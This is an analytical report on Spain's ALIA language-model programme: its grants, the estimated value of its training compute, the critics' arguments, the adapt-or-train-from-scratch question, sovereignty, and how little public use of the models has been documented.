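The usual figure for ALIA's cost is about €10 million, which is small for a national technology programme but leaves out some later grants and probably most of the computer time.

### The bill

At the launch, Sánchez put the initial investment at €10.1 million, according to El Periódico de Ceuta. The ministry had first announced that sum in May 2024. OSOR reports about €10 million for the development phase, which is probably the same money, since its figure covers the ALIA chapter of the government's AI strategy. In that chapter, the ministry's *Estrategia IA 2024* (2024) sets aside about €3.5 million for collecting text and €3 million for specialised models. If the €10.1 million covered the whole chapter, roughly €3.6 million remained for everything else, including the large general models.

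In August 2024 SEDIA granted BSC €8,430,605.74, and the official gazette's *Resolución de 3 de junio de 2025* (BOE, 2025) confirms that this money was for ALIA. BSC entered it in its accounts as "Development of ALIA Models" and split €7,664,600 of it between itself and four universities. BSC kept €2,056,600, and the universities of the Basque Country, Santiago de Compostela, Alicante and Jaén received €1,402,000 each. The budget has no line for computer time and assigns €5.5 million to staff and their overheads, €1.8 million to subcontractors, and the rest to travel and publicity.

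Little of this money can have paid for ALIA-40B's original training. BSC started that training around May 2024, three months before the grant, and the partners did not sign their agreement until June 2025. Under its terms, the state can reclaim the money if the partners spend it on earlier work. Their tasks included speech models, collections of legal and scientific text, small specialised models and new tests.

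The state has paid for more than the €10 million covers. In December 2024 SEDIA approved another €40.4 million for BSC, according to BOE's *Resolución de 18 de mayo de 2026* (2026). The grant funds supercomputing, language technology and help for businesses. Help for businesses accounts for €11.85 million, and some of the remaining €28.5 million was for the national language plan that includes ALIA.

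Praza Pública puts state funding for the Galician work at €3.4 million. The figure is more than twice Santiago's share of the ALIA agreement, probably because it covers three years and includes earlier programmes. Adding it to the €10 million would count some of the money twice.

The supercomputer is a separate expense. BSC reported in *El Gobierno de España refuerza las capacidades en IA* that the government planned to spend €90 million on upgrading MareNostrum 5 and strengthening the national supercomputing network. The ministry (2024) announced €98.86 million from Spain and other participating governments, and €98.33 million from the EU's supercomputing body, EuroHPC, for the AI Factory at BSC, which gives companies access to its machines. Many other projects use these machines, so critics who add these sums to ALIA's cost overstate it.

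### What the computer time was worth

Training a model takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, two to make the prediction and four to work out how to correct it. At its launch, ALIA-40B had 40.4 billion parameters and had processed 6.9 trillion tokens, so its training had taken roughly 6 × 40.4 billion × 6.9 trillion ≈ 1.7 × 10²⁴ operations.

A modern AI chip might perform 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, well below its advertised maximum. At that speed, the training would take about 1.2 million chip-hours, or 47 days on 1,024 chips. The table assumes a rental price of €2 to €4 per chip-hour, and all its figures are estimates.

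| Training run | Operations | Chip-hours | Value of computer time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ALIA-40B at launch (6.9 trillion tokens) | 1.7 × 10²⁴ | 1.2 million | €2.3–4.6 million |
| ALIA-40B, finished base model (9.37 trillion tokens) | 2.3 × 10²⁴ | 1.6 million | €3.2–6.3 million |
| A 170-billion-parameter model on the same text | 9.6 × 10²⁴ | 6.6 million | €13–27 million |
| An existing 70-billion-parameter model, trained further on 220 billion tokens | 9.2 × 10²² | 64,000 | €0.1–0.3 million |

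BSC took more than eight months to train ALIA on 6.9 trillion tokens, about five times as long as the estimate for 1,024 chips. On average, the training ran about as fast as it would have on 200 chips working without a break. MareNostrum 5 serves many research groups, so BSC probably had to wait for chips or use fewer of them. Breakdowns, restarts and slow communication between chips could also have slowed the training.

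The delay's effect on the cost depends on its cause, because running chips inefficiently uses extra chip-hours, while waiting in a queue uses none. If BSC had kept 1,024 chips occupied for the full eight months, the computer time would have been worth €12–24 million, more than the whole announced budget. The true value is probably nearer the lower estimate, though that estimate leaves out failed experiments and the smaller Salamandra models.

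### Too expensive or too small?

Marc Bara told Silicon that the planned uses did not justify the investment. His criticism does not depend on the exact sum, because even €10 million is a lot for a model that few people need. The opposite criticism is that Spain spent too little to compete. Teodoro Calonge raised a version of it in 2024, when he relayed leading developers' view that no single centre had enough computing power.

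The government's plan supports the second criticism. In the 2024 strategy, the ministry proposed models of 7, 22, 40 and 70 billion parameters, rising to 170 billion once BSC had upgraded MareNostrum 5. It thought a 70-billion-parameter model could give good results. ALIA-40B is still the programme's largest text model. Training a 170-billion-parameter model on the same text would have used computer time worth more than ALIA's whole announced budget.

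BSC could have trained a larger model with the same computing power, though, by using less text. OSOR cites a rule of thumb of 10 to 20 tokens per parameter, while ALIA-40B had more than 230. At 20 tokens per parameter, BSC could have trained a model of about 140 billion parameters on about 2.7 trillion tokens, which is roughly the size of its corpus. But a model that size would cost more than three times as much to run, and few town halls or small firms could host it. Spending more on training to make a model cheaper to use was sensible for a public programme, provided that people use it.

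Portugal has lower expectations of its national model, Amália. Paulo Dimas defended the project by saying that ChatGPT costs hundreds of millions of dollars and is not on a national scale, according to the Portuguese news agency Lusa (2026). He proposed narrower uses, such as helping teachers plan lessons and answering citizens' questions about public services. ALIA's budget is much better suited to uses like these than to building a rival to ChatGPT.

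### Adapting an open model instead

Bara would have adapted an existing model. HiTZ, the Basque language-technology centre, made Latxa this way, training Meta's Llama further on Basque text (continued pre-training). The government never ruled this method out, and the ministry planned to build some ALIA models from scratch and others from open models. It listed Latxa among the kinds of model it wanted in the family.

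Adapting an existing model is far cheaper than training one from scratch. Training an existing 70-billion-parameter model once on BSC's 220 billion tokens in the languages of Spain would take about 4 per cent of the computing that ALIA-40B needed. That share is worth perhaps €130,000 to €260,000. Even if experiments and mistakes raised the cost tenfold, adaptation would probably still cost less than training ALIA-40B did.

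Adapting an existing model would probably also produce a better one. The general 70-billion-parameter chat model that beat the unfinished ALIA-40B in Basque reading comprehension was clearly behind it only in Basque proficiency, and extra training on Basque text is well suited to closing that kind of gap. A team that adapted the larger model would start with its general knowledge and have to improve its Basque, while BSC had to build both from scratch.

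Adapting an existing model also has drawbacks. Too much training on new text can erase some of what the model learned earlier, so developers usually mix in text similar to the original training data. They may also have to replace the model's tokenizer, since one built mainly for English handles Basque inefficiently. Developers who adapt Llama must accept Meta's licence and cannot inspect all the text it was trained on.

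Because BSC trained ALIA from scratch, it chose its own sources and could record them. The ministry included the transparency and traceability rules of the EU's AI Act in the plan for collecting data. The state also controls the results of the later work, because under the agreement published in the BOE, the partners give SEDIA exclusive rights to exploit what they produce, and SEDIA chooses the licence. The legal position is therefore clearer than with a foreign model, but outsiders cannot check the whole corpus because BSC has not released it.

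Building skills is a better reason to train a model from scratch than quality is. María González Veracruz named boosting Spanish talent as one of ALIA's two aims, and most of the money in the university agreement pays for people. A team that only adapts models learns less about choosing a training mix, building a tokenizer or managing a training run that lasts several months. But the state could have gained much of that experience by training the 7-billion-parameter Salamandra from scratch and adapting someone else's larger model. That combination looks like better value than ALIA-40B, at least in Spanish, where BSC's large model did not clearly outperform much smaller ones.

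### Sharing the work with Europe

Countries can also pool their money, as the 20 organisations in OpenEuroLLM are doing. According to the ministry, González Veracruz said that ALIA was the European Commission's inspiration for that project, but she gave no evidence. Spain had already planned to work with its neighbours, and in the 2024 strategy the ministry called ALT-EDIC, a European alliance for large language models, strategic for the country.

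Countries that share a project can afford a larger model and avoid each training nearly the same one. But each government then has less control over which languages get priority. EuroLLM 9B nearly matched the unfinished ALIA-40B in Spanish reading comprehension but scored far lower in Basque. A Spanish programme has a much stronger reason than a European consortium to work on Basque.

The two approaches can support each other. SEDIA told OSOR that ALIA's main value is its contribution to a shared European infrastructure, including its data, tests and expertise as well as its models. But Spain could give a European project its Basque and Galician text without training a large general model of its own, so SEDIA's reply is a good defence of much of the programme but a weaker defence of ALIA-40B.

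### Quasar 438B and the meaning of sovereignty

In September 2026 the Spanish company Multiverse Computing, which specialises in shrinking AI models, released Quasar 438B and called it Europe's most intelligent AI model. Pastor (2026), in *La española Multiverse ha lanzado el modelo de IA más avanzado*, reported that it appeared to be a version of GLM-5.2, an open model that the Chinese laboratory Zhipu had released in June, rather than one trained from scratch.

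Quasar scored 43 on the Intelligence Index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Mistral Medium 3.5, from France's best-known AI company, scored 35, and the American model Fable 5.1 scored 66. The Spanish government has a financial interest in the matter because it invested €67 million in Multiverse in February 2025, more than six times ALIA's announced budget.

If Pastor is right, whether Quasar is a sovereign model depends on what Spain wants protection from. Zhipu cannot switch off a copy that Multiverse runs on its own machines, and Spanish users can keep their data in Spain. That may be enough for a public office worried about sending citizens' records abroad. But Multiverse would not know everything the original model was trained on, and it would depend on Zhipu or another laboratory for the next major improvement.

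ALIA gives Spain more independence, since BSC trained the base model itself and could train another. That independence is partial, because BSC relied on DeepSeek-V3 for most of the example conversations used to train the June 2026 version. BSC could replace those conversations, but even with a large public programme, it still found a foreign model useful at the stage of training whose effects users notice most.

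BSC promised at the launch that ALIA would strengthen the technological sovereignty of Spain and Europe. It has done so in the sense that Spain now has people who can build a language model, but it has done less to free Spanish users from foreign models, because they will switch only if they find ALIA good enough.

### Pilots and real use

Sánchez said in January 2025 that work was already under way on the Tax Agency's chatbot and the heart-failure tool. Seventeen months later, OSOR reported that officials on the tax project were still exploring tools built on ALIA. OSOR gave no results for the heart-failure project, Cardiomentor, and no number of patients or doctors.

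OSOR also linked ALIA to about 19 public-sector uses that GobTechLab, a government laboratory, was identifying and testing. The ministry's *Atlas de la IA en España* (2026), a review published in August, describes the same 19 cases as AI projects in general, including assistants for handling documents and supporting inspections. Some may use other models, so the 19 cases are not necessarily all ALIA services.

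The ministry also cites a December 2025 event where six groups demonstrated tools that use ALIA and related models for legal work, emergencies, news verification and public enquiries. In its August review, it listed uses of ALIA in town halls, the Alhambra and the Tax Agency. OSOR also described municipal assistants that answer routine questions and put official language into plainer words. Some of these may be working services, but the ministry's short descriptions do not distinguish them from trials.

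Usage figures would settle much of this. In the same August review, the ministry reported 9.2 million users for Mi Carpeta Ciudadana, the app where people see their dealings with the state. It didn't report how many users or requests ALIA had, or how many offices used it. It claimed that at least 20 per cent of ALIA's training was in the co-official languages, whereas they made up about 2.5 per cent of the original corpus, according to BSC. A ministry keen to show success would probably have published strong usage figures if it had them.

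The funding rules may be partly to blame. The ALIA grant came from the EU's recovery fund, and under the agreement published in the BOE, Spain's official gazette, the partners could not spend it on ordinary, recurring costs. They could use it to develop a chatbot but not to keep one running for years. That makes the blogger nataliaelv's complaint about the cost of running the models more serious, because even a successful pilot can end if no separate budget pays for its operation.

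### After June 2026

The recovery fund also set the programme's timetable. BOE's *Resolución de 27 de marzo de 2026* (2026) records that the partners had planned to finish in the first quarter of 2026 but extended their agreement to 30 June, the deadline for the Spanish recovery plan, without increasing the total budget. SEDIA had not finished defining the next phase by then. Praza Pública reported that when González Veracruz assured the Santiago researchers of continued support in April, she also asked the Galician government to contribute, as other regions with their own languages had done.

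On 21 September, Prime Minister Pedro Sánchez announced IA360, a set of actions for the following 12 months (La Moncloa, *Pedro Sánchez anuncia el Plan IA360*, 2026). According to Pastor, the plan includes "sovereign" models, €600 million to bring AI into companies and a computing centre with up to 100,000 AI chips. He noted that Spain had promised much the same in 2020, also with €600 million of public money, and thought too little had changed since. He counted MareNostrum 5 and the AI Factory as real achievements but had doubts about ALIA.

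The government's twelve-month deadline is short for a new sovereign model, since ALIA-40B took about 19 months from the start of training to the first tuned version. Improving ALIA-40B or adapting an open model would make the deadline easier to meet. A computing centre on the planned scale would remove one of the limits on ALIA, but it would not cover the cost of running the services or give public offices a reason to choose a Spanish model.
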